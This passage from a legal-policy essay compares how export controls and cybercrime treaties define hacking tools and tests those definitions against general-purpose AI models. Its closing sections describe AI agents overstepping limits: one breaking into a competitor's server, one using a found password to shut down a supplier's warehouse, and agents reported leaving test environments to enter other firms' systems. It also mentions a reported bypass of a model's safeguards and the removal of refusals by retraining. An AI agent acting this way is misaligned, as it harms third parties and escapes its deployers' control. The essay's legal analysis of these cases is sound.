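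Commerce withdrew the draft and went back to Wassenaar. It failed to persuade the other members in 2016 and succeeded in December 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sets out three changes:

- The controls on equipment and software now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, which describes the console a spyware operator uses more closely than "operation" did.
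- The controls on technology exempt information that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" (telling those who can fix a flaw about it) or "cyber incident response" (dealing with an attack).
- The controls on software exempt products that only deliver basic updates and upgrades.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American delegation, wrote in The Hill that the industry could "breathe easier". Hinck was more cautious, because the negotiators had fixed the controls but kept the broad definition of intrusion software, which might still cover defensive tools unrelated to disclosure or incident response.

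The American rule took effect in January 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. It added a general permission to export these items to most countries. An exporter loses the permission if he knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorisation. Using 2020 figures for the existing categories the rule affected, the Bureau counted 980 shipments, of which 120 would need a licence application. Industry came to tolerate the control only after its drafters added exemptions for certain activities and conditions about what exporters know.

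### The Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable that week. It had offered Mythos, a more capable model, only to a limited group because of the model's hacking ability, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026). The company could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

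The order defined no capability and instead imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but did not specify which military use the models made possible. The ban nevertheless applied equally to people with no link to those countries or to military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant.

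*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards in a way that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read code and repair its flaws. The company said the technique had found a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

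Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that account, and the government did not publish its evidence. A definition would have had to settle which test applies. If the test is uplift over other available models, Anthropic's reply, if true, is a complete defence. If the test is whether a model can help someone break into a computer, the reply is irrelevant, and the other models should have been removed too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on neither formal testing nor an agreed threshold.

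The government also had to choose what to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes the weights, the dangerous outputs and access to the running model. Weights suit export control best, because a person can copy them and carry them abroad. But a company that offers its model over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect its foreign engineers. A control on outputs would target harmful material, such as working attack code, but would depend on how well the company's filters worked. Commerce chose to control access, the broadest of the three.

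That choice was legally doubtful. According to the Harvard essay, Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules and had said that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The department's best defense is probably that a rival can use distillation, training its own model on the answers it collects from someone else's. The essay disputes this argument because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

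About two weeks after the order, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again, according to Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

An earlier US control on AI models had a clear definition. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It left out models whose weights were already public, according to *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. A company could have quickly checked whether its own model met the threshold, but the threshold didn't measure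 whether the model could hack. The June 2026 order was a response to hacking ability, but no other company could have told from it whether its own model would be next.

According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the government's later framework for testing new models concerns general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Like the EU's definition, this identifies the leading models but does not specify a danger, so the gap remains.

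### Purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its intended use. Every toxic chemical counts as one "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, and only as long as the "types and quantities" are consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack, so chlorine is lawful in a waterworks but not in a bomb. The definition also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't depend on the treaty's lists of chemicals, which determine what states must declare and inspectors may visit. The "types and quantities" condition makes the test workable, since inspectors can't see intentions but can ask why a fertiliser plant holds several tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient.

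### Applying the definitions to a general-purpose model

Suppose that a company offers a model which writes software, answers medical questions and is very good at finding flaws in code.

A conduct definition covers a customer who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the cybercrime treaties already do this without mentioning AI. It does not easily cover the company that developed the model, which did not intend the break-in. It also does not cover a break-in that nobody asked the model to carry out, because the offence requires a person who acted intentionally. A treaty could instead list acts by developers, such as training a large model without notifying a regulator or publishing weights without testing the model. Inspectors could check for these acts in records, and nobody would have to prove that harm would follow. The treaty would still need a threshold in computing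 power or capability to identify the models to which the duties applied.

A capability definition can identify them, and it applies before any harm occurs, whether the danger comes from a customer or from the model acting alone. The Wassenaar wording shows that such a definition can be too broad or too narrow. A phrase such as "able to find and exploit software flaws" could be read to cover nearly every strong coding model, just as "modification of the standard execution path" covered ordinary engineering tools. Read literally, the 2013 entry might not cover the company's model, because nobody "specially designed" it to operate spyware, although it may be better at hacking than the products the entry was meant to control.

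The fix that Wassenaar's members made in 2017 would not work well for general-purpose models either. Members could single out "command and control" software because spyware makers sell a separate console for running their spyware. A general-purpose model has no separate component like this. The same weights can be used to repair a flaw or exploit it, so negotiators could not exempt the defensive item and control the offensive one. They would have to write the exemption for a user or a use. The design test still works for a specialised system, such as a model that someone has retrained on virus data to help with a weapon. The cybercrime treaties' article on hacking tools has a comparable test, based on what a tool was primarily designed for and what its holder intends.

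A definition based on purpose fits the company's customers better than the company, which can truthfully say that its purpose is to sell a product with many uses. An inspector would also have little to compare with that stated purpose, because copying weights costs almost nothing and a "quantity" of them means little. The nearest equivalents are whether the company removed the safeguards, what it added to the training data, and to whom it gave the unrestricted version. Judging each customer's purpose is harder still. In June 2026 Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, which is much simpler than judging their intentions.

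Negotiators can combine these approaches. The final American rule on intrusion software lists a capability, exempts certain conduct and includes a condition about unauthorised use. An AI agreement could use a capability threshold to decide which models a developer must test and report, and a list of acts to state what the developer must then do. It could use purpose to decide who may have the version with fewer safeguards, much as OpenAI already does with Astra.

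This combination works only while a developer controls access to its model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't check users' purposes or withdraw their permission, and a government can prosecute only the misuse it discovers. For open-weight models, nearly all of the protection would have to come from the capability test, which the developer would have to apply before publication.

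## Drafting for tools with lawful and unlawful uses

Most offences in the cybercrime treaties concern what someone does to another person's computer or data, but one concerns tools, and a person can commit it before anyone has broken into anything. This offence, "Misuse of devices", is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention and Article 11 of the UN convention. Its drafters had to decide when a program with lawful uses counts as a criminal's tool, and anyone writing rules for AI models faces a similar question.

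### From "illegal devices" to "misuse of devices"

The committee that wrote the Budapest Convention met in private from 1997. According to Baron's *A Critique of the International Cybercrime Treaty*, a letter from the Dutch justice minister to his parliament in December 1999 gave outsiders some basic details, including a plan to outlaw hacking tools. The Council of Europe's *Draft Convention on Cyber-crime*, published in April 2000, was already the nineteenth version.

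Article 6 of that draft, titled "Illegal Devices", would have required states to punish anyone who produced, sold, imported or distributed a program "designed or adapted" for illegal access, interception, or interference with data or systems. The negotiators had not yet chosen between three adverbs, "specifically", "primarily" and "particularly", so they left them in square brackets. The draft already required the person to act without right and to intend that someone use the tool for an offence. It had no exception for security testing.

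That June the draft started an argument on the mailing list for Nmap, a free program that finds which computers on a network are switched on and what services they offer. Ford (2000) thought writing Nmap was no more a crime than building a crane with a wrecking ball, and that the crime would be swinging the ball at a neighbour's house. Black (2000) replied that Nmap's users would be safe but its author and the sites that distributed it would not. He relied on *dolus eventualis*, a concept in continental European law that treats people as intending a result if they foresee that it may happen and accept it. An author who puts a scanner on a public website knows that somebody will probably misuse it.

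Security professionals protested more formally through the editorial board of CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a shared list that gives each known software flaw a standard name. In May 2000, members from 26 of the board's 28 organisations voted to accept a statement. In its final text, which Snapp (2000) quoted in a reply to the board's mailing list, the board told the drafters that nobody could reliably distinguish criminals' software from the software used to test defences, and that the two were "often identical". Administrators, researchers and teachers wrote and shared programs that exploited known flaws. The board asked the drafters to delete the clause on devices and programs because the articles on intrusion and damage already covered any improper use.

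An earlier version, CVE's *Second draft of CyberCrime Treaty Statement* (2000), went further, predicting that a ban would hardly affect criminals, since the police rarely caught them anyway, and would turn young enthusiasts into offenders before they could become useful professionals. Statewatch's *CoE "cybercrime" convention* records that the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, a coalition of rights groups, also warned that the treaty would hold back network security techniques.

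Some of the organisations on the board sold testing tools, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. Their claim that nobody could tell the tools apart was also too strong, because some programs can only be used to cause harm. The claim was much more convincing for scanners and for code that demonstrates a flaw.

The Council of Europe's committee first responded with a footnote in the October 2000 version, leaving the article unchanged. In it, the committee acknowledged "several comments from industry" that cracking tools also served to test security. It promised that the explanatory report would treat such testing as "with right" and that the prosecution would have to prove the conduct was unlawful. Another footnote gave Black some support by asking states to avoid, where possible, excluding *dolus eventualis* from their reading of "intent".

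The committee changed the article in November. In the new Council of Europe text, titled "Misuse of Devices", it settled on the word "primarily" and added a paragraph on authorised testing. A further paragraph, still in square brackets, let states opt out of most of the article. The CVE board had asked for the clause to be deleted. The opt-out instead allowed each government to leave the clause out of its own law.

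### Why the drafters rejected both extremes

The Council of Europe argued in its explanatory report that the offence was needed because hackers need tools, demand for those tools creates a black market, and police can fight that market better if they can act before a break-in. The drafters pointed to a 1929 treaty against counterfeiting money that had taken a similar approach. The CVE board's proposal would not have let police act that early, because the articles on intrusion and damage apply only once someone has attacked a system or tried to.

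The drafters debated two simpler rules "at length" and rejected both. The first would have covered only devices made exclusively or specifically for crime. They thought this would create "insurmountable difficulties of proof", presumably because a defendant could nearly always name some lawful use. The second would have covered every device, including those legally made and sold, and made guilt depend only on the person's intent. They noted that states had not taken that approach even with counterfeiting.

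The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime limits the devices it covers to those "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily for the purpose of committing an offence", according to its explanatory report. The report adds that this condition alone "will usually exclude dual-use devices", meaning tools with both lawful and unlawful uses. The word "usually" leaves room for exceptions, which the report doesn't specify.

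### The elements of the offence

A prosecutor has to prove each of the following about a program. The Council of Europe's comparison of the two treaties shows that they use nearly the same words.

The first element is that the program must be designed or adapted primarily for an offence. "Adapted" covers a lawful tool that someone has altered for crime. Neither treaty explains how to weigh a program's purposes, so a court could reach different answers depending on whether it looked at the program's functions, advertising or users.

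The person must also have acted without right. According to the explanatory report, companies that build cracking tools to test their own products act with right. Baron objected that this protects professionals better than it protects other people. Someone who wants to test his home network may find that nobody in his country can sell him the tool, and companies that offer strangers cash prizes for breaking into their systems depend on amateurs having such tools.

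The seller must sell the program deliberately and also intend that someone use it for one of the listed offences. Lawyers call this aim of bringing about a further result specific intent. The drafters said in the report that they added this requirement, which they described as "direct" intent, to avoid criminalising people who put such products on the market for legitimate reasons. On that reading, a seller who merely knows that some buyers may misuse his product does not commit the offence. Under the report, therefore, the looser meaning of intent that had worried Black does not apply to this article.

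Under a separate paragraph, the article imposes no liability on someone whose purpose is not to commit an offence, "such as for the authorised testing or protection" of a system. The words "such as" make testing an example, so teaching should qualify too. Carl-Friedrich Stuckenberg, a criminal lawyer then at the University of Bonn, considered the paragraph legally unnecessary because a tester has no criminal intent. But he still wanted its content on record, as he told the German parliament in an expert opinion (Stuckenberg (2007), in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, discussed further below).

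Finally, a state can make a reservation and leave out the whole offence except for selling, distributing or otherwise making available passwords and other access data. Unlike a program, a password need only be "capable" of opening a system, whatever it was designed for, so guilt depends on the person's intent and on whether they acted without right. The drafters rejected that test for programs, but a password has few uses other than getting into the system it belongs to.

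The UN negotiators kept all of these elements and made three substantive changes. They added "obtaining" to the list of acts, and access credentials and electronic signatures to the provision on passwords. They also removed a sentence in the Budapest text that let states make liability depend on possessing several such items. The Council of Europe's drafters had regarded the number of items as evidence of criminal intent. Under the UN text a single item is enough, although a state can still reserve the right not to punish possession.

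The UN convention has no explanatory report. The sentence about dual-use devices, the description of intent as direct, and the example of companies testing their own products all come from the Council of Europe's report. A court in a country that has joined only the UN convention may consult that report because the two conventions' wording is so similar, but it is not required to.

### Germany's section 202c

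German legislators put the article into national law in August 2007 but left out some of its safeguards. Section 202c of the criminal code set a sentence of up to one year in prison for anyone who prepared data espionage or interception by making, obtaining, selling or distributing computer programs "whose purpose is the commission of such an act".

Stuckenberg had compared the bill with Article 6 for a parliamentary hearing that March. The bill omitted the treaty's word "primarily". Read strictly, it might have covered only programs whose sole purpose was crime, but the government's commentary said it was enough if crime was *also* a purpose. The bill also replaced the treaty's intent requirement with the word "prepares", which under general German law includes *dolus eventualis*, and it left out the treaty's paragraph on testing. It was narrower than the treaty in that it did not punish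 possession, but Stuckenberg thought this made no practical difference, since anyone who possesses a program has first obtained it.

He also described how a court could find that people doing defensive work had the necessary intent. Experts who defend against a new virus usually discuss it in online forums and send one another copies. They know that a stranger may take a copy and use it, and they accept that risk because they can't do the work otherwise. He expected that programmers, who are not lawyers, would avoid anything that might be illegal.

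The upper house of parliament asked whether the bill sufficiently protected people acting in good faith. The government replied that the bill did not cover dual-use tools, and kept its wording. The lower house's legal committee then stated that courts should read the section in line with Article 6. In September 2007, a month after the law took effect, the magazine TecChannel filed a criminal complaint against the government's information security office for promoting the password cracker John the Ripper, according to Feil Rechtsanwälte's *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007).

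The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) ruled on the section in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). One complainant had run a company that tested clients' networks, partly with programs from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a professor in Berlin who taught with Nmap and similar tools and offered them for download on his website. He assumed that a few of his students used them illegally, and he had heard of cases.

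The court declined to hear the complaints because it found that the section did not apply to what the complainants did. A program counts only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of using it for the listed crimes, and that intention must be objectively evident. Being suitable for crime, even specifically suitable, is not enough. The judges said a broader reading would violate the constitutional rule that a criminal law must be clear in its text. They also said testers may obtain actual malware, even from dubious forums, if the owner of the system they are testing agrees. According to *Das BVerfG und § 202c StGB*, a talk published by the Chaos Computer Club, most of the complainants' tools were not covered, and the complainants lacked criminal intent for the rest.

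That gave testers roughly the protection the treaty had intended, two years late and with no change to the statute. In January 2013, a proposed amendment to a Bundestag inquiry commission's report still described doubts among security companies and universities, and recommended reviewing whether the wording needed to be more precise (Bundestag, 2013).

### The UK's "likely to be used"

The British Parliament chose a broader test. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which it added in 2006, applies to any "article", including a program, whatever its maker designed it for. The section makes it an offence to make or supply an article intending it to be used for a computer crime, to obtain one for that purpose, or to supply one believing that it is "likely to be used" for such a crime.

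UK law covers every device and relies on the person's state of mind, an approach the Budapest drafters had rejected. Its supply offence goes further, because the supplier doesn't have to want the crime to happen. The UK was free to do this because the treaty sets a minimum, which national law may extend according to the explanatory report. Prosecutors limit the effect through their own guidance, under which they consider whether a tool is on general sale, how widely it is used lawfully, and whether someone developed it for crime. But prosecutors can rewrite the guidance, and a defendant can't rely on it in court as they could on the statute.

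### A scanner, a password cracker and a malware kit

Nmap falls clearly outside Article 6 because its author designed it to map networks, which is ordinary maintenance work, and not primarily to commit an offence. Ford assumed that possessing Nmap in order to commit a crime would "certainly" be covered, but the possession offence applies only to items that meet the design test. Someone who downloads Nmap to plan a computer intrusion therefore commits no Article 6 offence by downloading it. In Britain the download is an offence, because that person has obtained an article for use in a computer crime.

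The Berlin professor is a harder case under British law. He believes a few students will misuse the program, but he probably does not believe any particular copy is likely to be misused. If one student in fifty misuses it, a copy picked at random has a 2% chance of being misused, which few people would call likely.

A password cracker is harder to classify. Stuckenberg described an administrator who regularly runs one on his own users' passwords so he can tell people with weak ones to change them. An intruder runs the same program to break in. The code doesn't show which of them it was written for, and a court that counted each kind of user might reach a different answer from one that looked at the author's stated purpose. Under the German ruling, only what the developer intended and visibly built matters. But the treaties' password rule covers the passwords the program recovers, so an intruder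 who sells them for a break-in is guilty whatever the program was designed for.

Suppose a seller on a criminal forum advertises a kit that steals bank logins and hides from antivirus software, with instructions for use. The kit meets the design test under every version of the law, and the advertisement is good evidence of the seller's intent. An analyst who buys a copy to build a defence against it has a prohibited kind of tool, so whether he breaks the law depends entirely on his purpose and his right to have it.

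So the design test protects the scanner's author without an inquiry into his intent, and the intent test distinguishes the analyst from the criminal. Stuckenberg predicted that German prosecutors would rarely use section 202c, because few programs serve mainly illegal ends and intent is hard to prove without such a program. That is a real drawback of a narrow test, although anyone who uses a lawful tool to break in or cause damage can still be prosecuted for those offences.

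### A general-purpose AI model

A general-purpose model does not meet the design test, however good it is at hacking, because its developer built it to write, translate, program and answer questions. No court could find that it was designed primarily for crime. Two assumptions behind the test no longer hold.

The login-stealing function of a malware kit is evidence of its maker's purpose, because someone had to write it. A model's hacking ability is not evidence of purpose in this way, since most of it can remain even when the developer tries to remove it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

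The other assumption is that a tool's main use is a fair guide to its danger. Suppose ten million people use a model and one in ten thousand uses it to break into computers. That makes 1,000 attackers, although 99.99% of users do nothing wrong. The test would ban a malware kit with fifty buyers, all of them criminals, but not the model, which has twenty times as many criminal users.

Britain's "likely to be used" test looks more promising because it applies regardless of what a tool was designed for, but its result depends on what counts as the article. If the article is each customer's access, misuse is very unlikely, as with the professor's copies of Nmap. If it is the model itself, running on the company's servers for ten million people, someone is almost certain to use it for a crime, and every developer of a capable model would be committing an offence. A treaty that borrowed the phrase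 would have to define the article, and it would still need a threshold for how much misuse is too much.

### A version tuned for intrusion

Developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on chosen examples, such as records of successful break-ins. The word "adapted" covers this well, and the resulting model's main purpose may be breaking into computers. But breaking in is an offence only when done without permission. A security company that tunes a model to test its clients' networks has adapted it for lawful work, even though its weights could be nearly identical to those of a model that a criminal gang tuned for unauthorised break-ins.

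A court would therefore have to look at the evidence around the model, as the German judges did when they required objective signs of intent. It could examine who the customers were, how the seller advertised the model, and whether the training rewarded it for hiding from the victim's defenders. This approach is workable against a seller who advertises to criminals, but an inspector who has only the weights can't use it.

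The design test also does not depend on who ends up with the model. If OpenAI built a version of Astra solely for its approved testers and defenders, that version would be lawful under both treaties. A stolen copy of its weights would still be designed for defence. The theft would be a crime, but possessing the copy with intent to attack a hospital would not be an offence under Article 6 or Article 11.

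Removing a model's safeguards raises a similar problem. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing requests. This adapts the model to answer all questions, including those from novelists and safety testers, so its primary purpose is not to commit an offence. The change may still help criminals more than any new hacking skill would. To cover it, a drafter would have to name the removal of safeguards as a separate act and decide who may do it.

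### The software built around a model

A model on its own produces text. To attack a network, it needs software that passes its commands to other programs, returns the results and lets it try again. Engineers call this software a scaffold or harness, and they use the same kind of software to have a model repair code.

The treaty test works better for scaffolds, because people write them with definite functions in mind. A scaffold that selects victims, conceals its activity and sends ransom demands meets the test as clearly as the malware kit does, while a general scaffold for programming work does not. The Council of Europe explains in guidance notes from the Budapest Convention's cybercrime committee that the convention's neutral wording is meant to cover new forms of malware. Even a page of written instructions that makes an ordinary model carry out attacks might count as a "program", since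 it causes a computer to perform a function, but a court would have to decide.

Prosecutors could use this against people who sell such software, but it would do less to limit the danger. Most of the ability is in the model, which is lawful, and a capable model can help its user write a new scaffold in an afternoon.

The rule on passwords may be more useful to an AI company than the rule on programs. A customer's key to a restricted model is an access credential for a computer system. Anyone who sells stolen keys so that others can get into that system without permission commits an offence under the UN text, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show what the model was designed for. The rule protects access limits that a company has chosen to set, but it doesn't require any company to set them.

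Changing the adverb would not make the design test work for the general-purpose model itself. With "exclusively", the article would cover no such model. With the German government's "also", it could cover nearly all of them, if a court inferred a model's purpose from what it can do. "Primarily" gives the same result for a weak model and a very dangerous one, because both are designed mainly for purposes other than crime.

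## Writing intent and authorisation into the definition

The UN convention's misuse-of-devices article, which covers hacking tools, depends on four other offences in Articles 7 to 10: illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data and interference with systems. The EFF warned negotiators that if those offences cover honest security tests, the misuse-of-devices article may also cover the tools that testers use. Much of the protection for people who defend computers therefore depends on how those four articles define the offences.

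### The four offences and their conditions

Article 7 covers entering a computer system. Article 8 covers illegal interception, which means using technical means to capture non-public data in transit, such as the traffic on an office network. Article 9 covers damaging or altering data. Article 10 covers seriously hindering a system by sending it data or tampering with its data, such as by flooding a hospital's booking site with requests until it stops responding.

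All four offences require the person to act intentionally and without right. "Intentionally" means only that the person meant to do the act, whatever the motive. Someone who enters a private system through a mistyped address hasn't committed illegal access, but someone who enters on purpose to test its security has acted intentionally.

Most of the other conditions are ones that a state "may require" in its own law, according to the convention's text in Treaty Database:

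| Offence | Intentional and without right | Dishonest or criminal intent | Breach of security measures | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (Art. 7) | Mandatory | Optional | Optional | Absent |
| Interception (Art. 8) | Mandatory | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Data interference (Art. 9) | Mandatory | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| System interference (Art. 10) | Mandatory | Absent | Absent | Absent, but the hindering must be "serious" |

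A state can also limit access and interception to computers that are connected to other computers.

The Council of Europe's comparison of the texts shows that the UN negotiators changed little here. They added "or criminal" to the Budapest phrase "dishonest intent". They also let a party write into its law that data interference is punishable only when it causes serious harm. Under Budapest, a party must enter a formal reservation to do this.

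### The security experts' letter

In February 2024 the EFF sent the negotiators a letter on behalf of 124 signatories. The signatories included the well-known computer security academics Bruce Schneier and Ross Anderson, the founder of the hacker conference DEF CON, and companies that run programmes for reporting security flaws.

The signatories objected to "without right" itself. A researcher can't ask permission to find a particular flaw, they argued, because nobody, including the system's owner, knows that it exists. They also warned that the phrase could turn a breach of a website's terms of service, ordinarily a civil matter, into a crime. They asked for these changes:

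- Illegal access should require the bypassing of a security measure, and the measure should be "effective". Changing one's IP address, reading a website's code or opening an unpublished web address would then be lawful.
- Access and interception should require an intent to cause damage, defraud or harm.
- Both interference offences should require malicious intent and serious harm.
- The treaty should explicitly exempt good-faith security research.
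- When several states want to prosecute the same researcher, they should settle on the most appropriate one. The draft asked them only to consult with a view to "coordinating their actions".

By June, according to EFF (2024), negotiators had provisionally agreed the full articles on data and system interference and the opening paragraphs of those on access and interception. The optional conditions on access and interception were still open, and the EFF urged delegates to fight for them. The final text keeps these conditions as options and includes none of the five changes.

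### The case for the adopted wording

The adopted wording keeps the compromise the Budapest drafters reached in 2001. Some countries treat entering someone's computer as a wrong in itself, like trespass, while others punish it only if the intruder broke through a security measure or meant to do harm. The wording sets a few mandatory conditions and lets countries add optional ones, so both kinds of country can join without rewriting their laws.

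Requiring malice would also have weakened cooperation between states. Police often find an intruder in a network before he has taken anything, when his purpose is hardest to prove. If the treaty had covered only malicious entry, it would not have obliged states to criminalise other intrusions or help investigate them.

Article 21(8) supports the same defence. It leaves the description of the offences, and of "applicable legal defences", to each state's domestic law, so a government that wants to protect researchers can create a defence for them without breaching the treaty.

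That reply is correct, but it also means that governments can choose not to protect them. The signatories' wording had the same weakness, because the treaty sets a minimum that national law may exceed. If the UN text had required malicious intent, a state could still have punished harmless intrusions under its own law, although it would have had a weaker claim to other states' help. Only the explicit exemption, written as a duty, would have barred a state from prosecuting. Article 53, on preventing cybercrime, mentions security researchers but creates no such duty.

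### Reporting a flaw found without permission

Suppose a researcher notices that a clinic's website shows her test results at an address ending in her patient number. She changes the last digit, sees a stranger's results, closes the page and reports the flaw to the clinic that evening.

Under Article 7 with no added conditions, she has probably committed a crime, because she meant to open the page and the clinic had not allowed her to see it. If prosecuted, she could argue that the clinic permitted people to open the page by publishing it to the whole internet.

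If her country requires a breach of security measures, she is safe, because there were none to breach. If she had also tricked a login page, she would have to rely on the condition about intent. That condition covers "the intent of obtaining electronic data or other dishonest or criminal intent", and she did intend to obtain some data, since she could not confirm the flaw otherwise. The word "other" suggests that the drafters had dishonest data-gathering in mind, so she would have a good argument, though it might not succeed.

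The signatories' wording protects her in both versions, but it also protects a man who gets past the login to read his neighbour's results out of curiosity and tells nobody. He did not intend to damage, defraud or harm anyone, yet most people would want the law to cover what he did. A person who finds the flaw innocently and only later demands money for keeping quiet would also be hard to convict of illegal access, though not of extortion. An exemption for people who report what they find would separate her from these two better than a test of malice does.

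Researchers have faced such charges. According to the EFF, Argentina prosecuted the software developer Joaquín Sorianello in 2015 for demonstrating a flaw in election systems, although the government concluded that he had meant no harm and caused no serious damage. In 2018 Canadian authorities accused a 19-year-old of unauthorised use of a computer for downloading public records from a government website.

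Prosecutors can decline such cases, but the UN convention gives them a reason not to. Article 21(3) requires states to try to ensure that prosecutors use their discretion "to maximize the effectiveness of law enforcement measures". A defence in the researcher's own country may not protect her abroad, because a state may claim jurisdiction over an offence against one of its nationals. If the stranger whose results she saw was a foreign national, the stranger's country could also investigate her.

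### Lawful government conduct

"Without right" also protects officials. The Explanatory Report to the Budapest Convention lists legislation, a court, an executive decision, a contract and the owner's consent as possible sources of a person's authority to act. The convention therefore does not criminalise what a government lawfully does to keep order, protect national security or investigate crime. For example, police who copy a suspect's server under a warrant commit no offence, although an officer who copies it for a friend may.

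In August 2024 Iran tried to remove the phrase from two other UN offences, on child sexual abuse material and on sharing intimate images without consent. The committee rejected the proposals by 98 votes to 44 and 99 to 38, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024). Iran's attempt to delete a human rights paragraph got only 23 votes. The phrase may have looked offensive in these offences because it could imply that someone has a right to such images. But police officers have to keep them as evidence, and without the phrase they would depend entirely on national exceptions.

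The phrase doesn't protect spies from prosecution by the states they hack. An intelligence officer who hacks a foreign ministry has authority under his own country's law but not under the ministry's. The UN convention lets a state claim jurisdiction over offences committed against itself, so the victim state can charge him, as American prosecutors have charged Russian and Chinese officers under US law.

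AI laws more often exclude state activity by category, as California's SB 53 does with lawful federal activity. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a contractor. The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence entirely. It also lets each party exempt activities that protect national security, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions.

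Exclusions for military and intelligence work are simple, and without them governments might refuse to join an agreement that exposed their intelligence work. But they would do more damage in a treaty on dangerous capabilities than in a consumer law, because a government may well build the most dangerous system in a military laboratory. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention would have achieved little if it had exempted armies.

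Copying "without right" into an AI treaty would not solve this. In a hacking case, the relevant permission usually comes from the computer's owner, who is also the person an attack would hurt. Permission to develop a dangerous model would come from the developer's government, while many of the people at risk would live in other countries. If "without right" meant "without a national licence", each state could license its own laboratories without breaking the treaty. Negotiators would have to set minimum conditions for the licence, such as testing and protection of the weights, and apply them to government projects too. A state could then keep a project's purpose secret but would have to disclose that the project existed.

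### What the user, the deployer and the developer know

Three parties may contribute to an AI system's harmful act, though one company can fill all three roles. The user gives the system instructions. The deployer is the business that builds it into a product or puts it to work, and decides which accounts and systems it can reach. The developer trained the model.

A user who tells a model to break into a hospital's network has the intent that Article 7 requires, and the conversation is good evidence of it. Intent is harder to judge when the instructions are vague. Suppose a sales manager asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to find out what a competitor charges its largest customers, and the agent breaks into the competitor's server. The manager wanted the prices but may never have thought about how the agent would get them. If he foresaw that the agent might break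 in and accepted that, a court that recognises *dolus eventualis* could convict him, but a court that requires direct intent could not.

Agents also make the complaint about terms of service more pressing. Someone might ask an agent to compare prices at twenty shops, several of which forbid automated visits in their terms. If breaching those terms makes access "without right", that person has committed several crimes. In 2017, LinkedIn invoked American cybercrime law against hiQ Labs, a company that used automated tools to collect data from public profiles. An appeals court ultimately held that collecting data from public websites did not violate that law. The ruling does little to resolve the question in other countries, or for pages behind a login.

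The deployer knows which passwords the agent has and can see what it does with them. The Budapest Convention requires that a company be liable when poor supervision by one of its leading people allowed someone under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit. The rule covers only offences committed by a "natural person", but negotiators could extend it to AI systems acting under a company's authority. The UN convention has no such rule. Its Article 18 requires only that companies be liable for "participation" in the offences, consistent with each state's legal principles.

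The developer is furthest from any single act but usually knows most about what the model can do. It may know from its own tests that the model can break into well-defended systems, and from experience that some customers will try to use it that way. This knowledge isn't intent to help them. Article 19 makes an accomplice guilty only if he participates intentionally, and the Budapest text requires that he intend the offence to happen. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on developers' legal duties, argues that general-purpose models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities "regardless of intended use". On that view, the developer's duties should depend on what it knows, or ought to find out, about the model's abilities.

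### Harm that nobody intended

Suppose a logistics company asks an AI agent to restore a broken data feed by morning. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old file, logs in to the supplier's server and changes a setting, which shuts down the supplier's warehouse.

No human has committed an offence under Articles 7 to 10. The employee wanted a working feed, the company had not told the agent to use the password, and the developer had never heard of the supplier. The agent acted without right, but neither treaty provides for intent in a machine.

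Such cases have already happened, as companies' agents have left test environments and entered other firms' systems. Representative Sara Jacobs cited those break-ins when she and two colleagues announced the SAFE AI Act, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Outsiders may not learn the facts a court would need. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers.

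### Intent, recklessness and strict liability

Lawmakers can hold a developer responsible without requiring proof that it wanted the harm. They can choose among several standards, which differ in what they require about the developer's state of mind or care.

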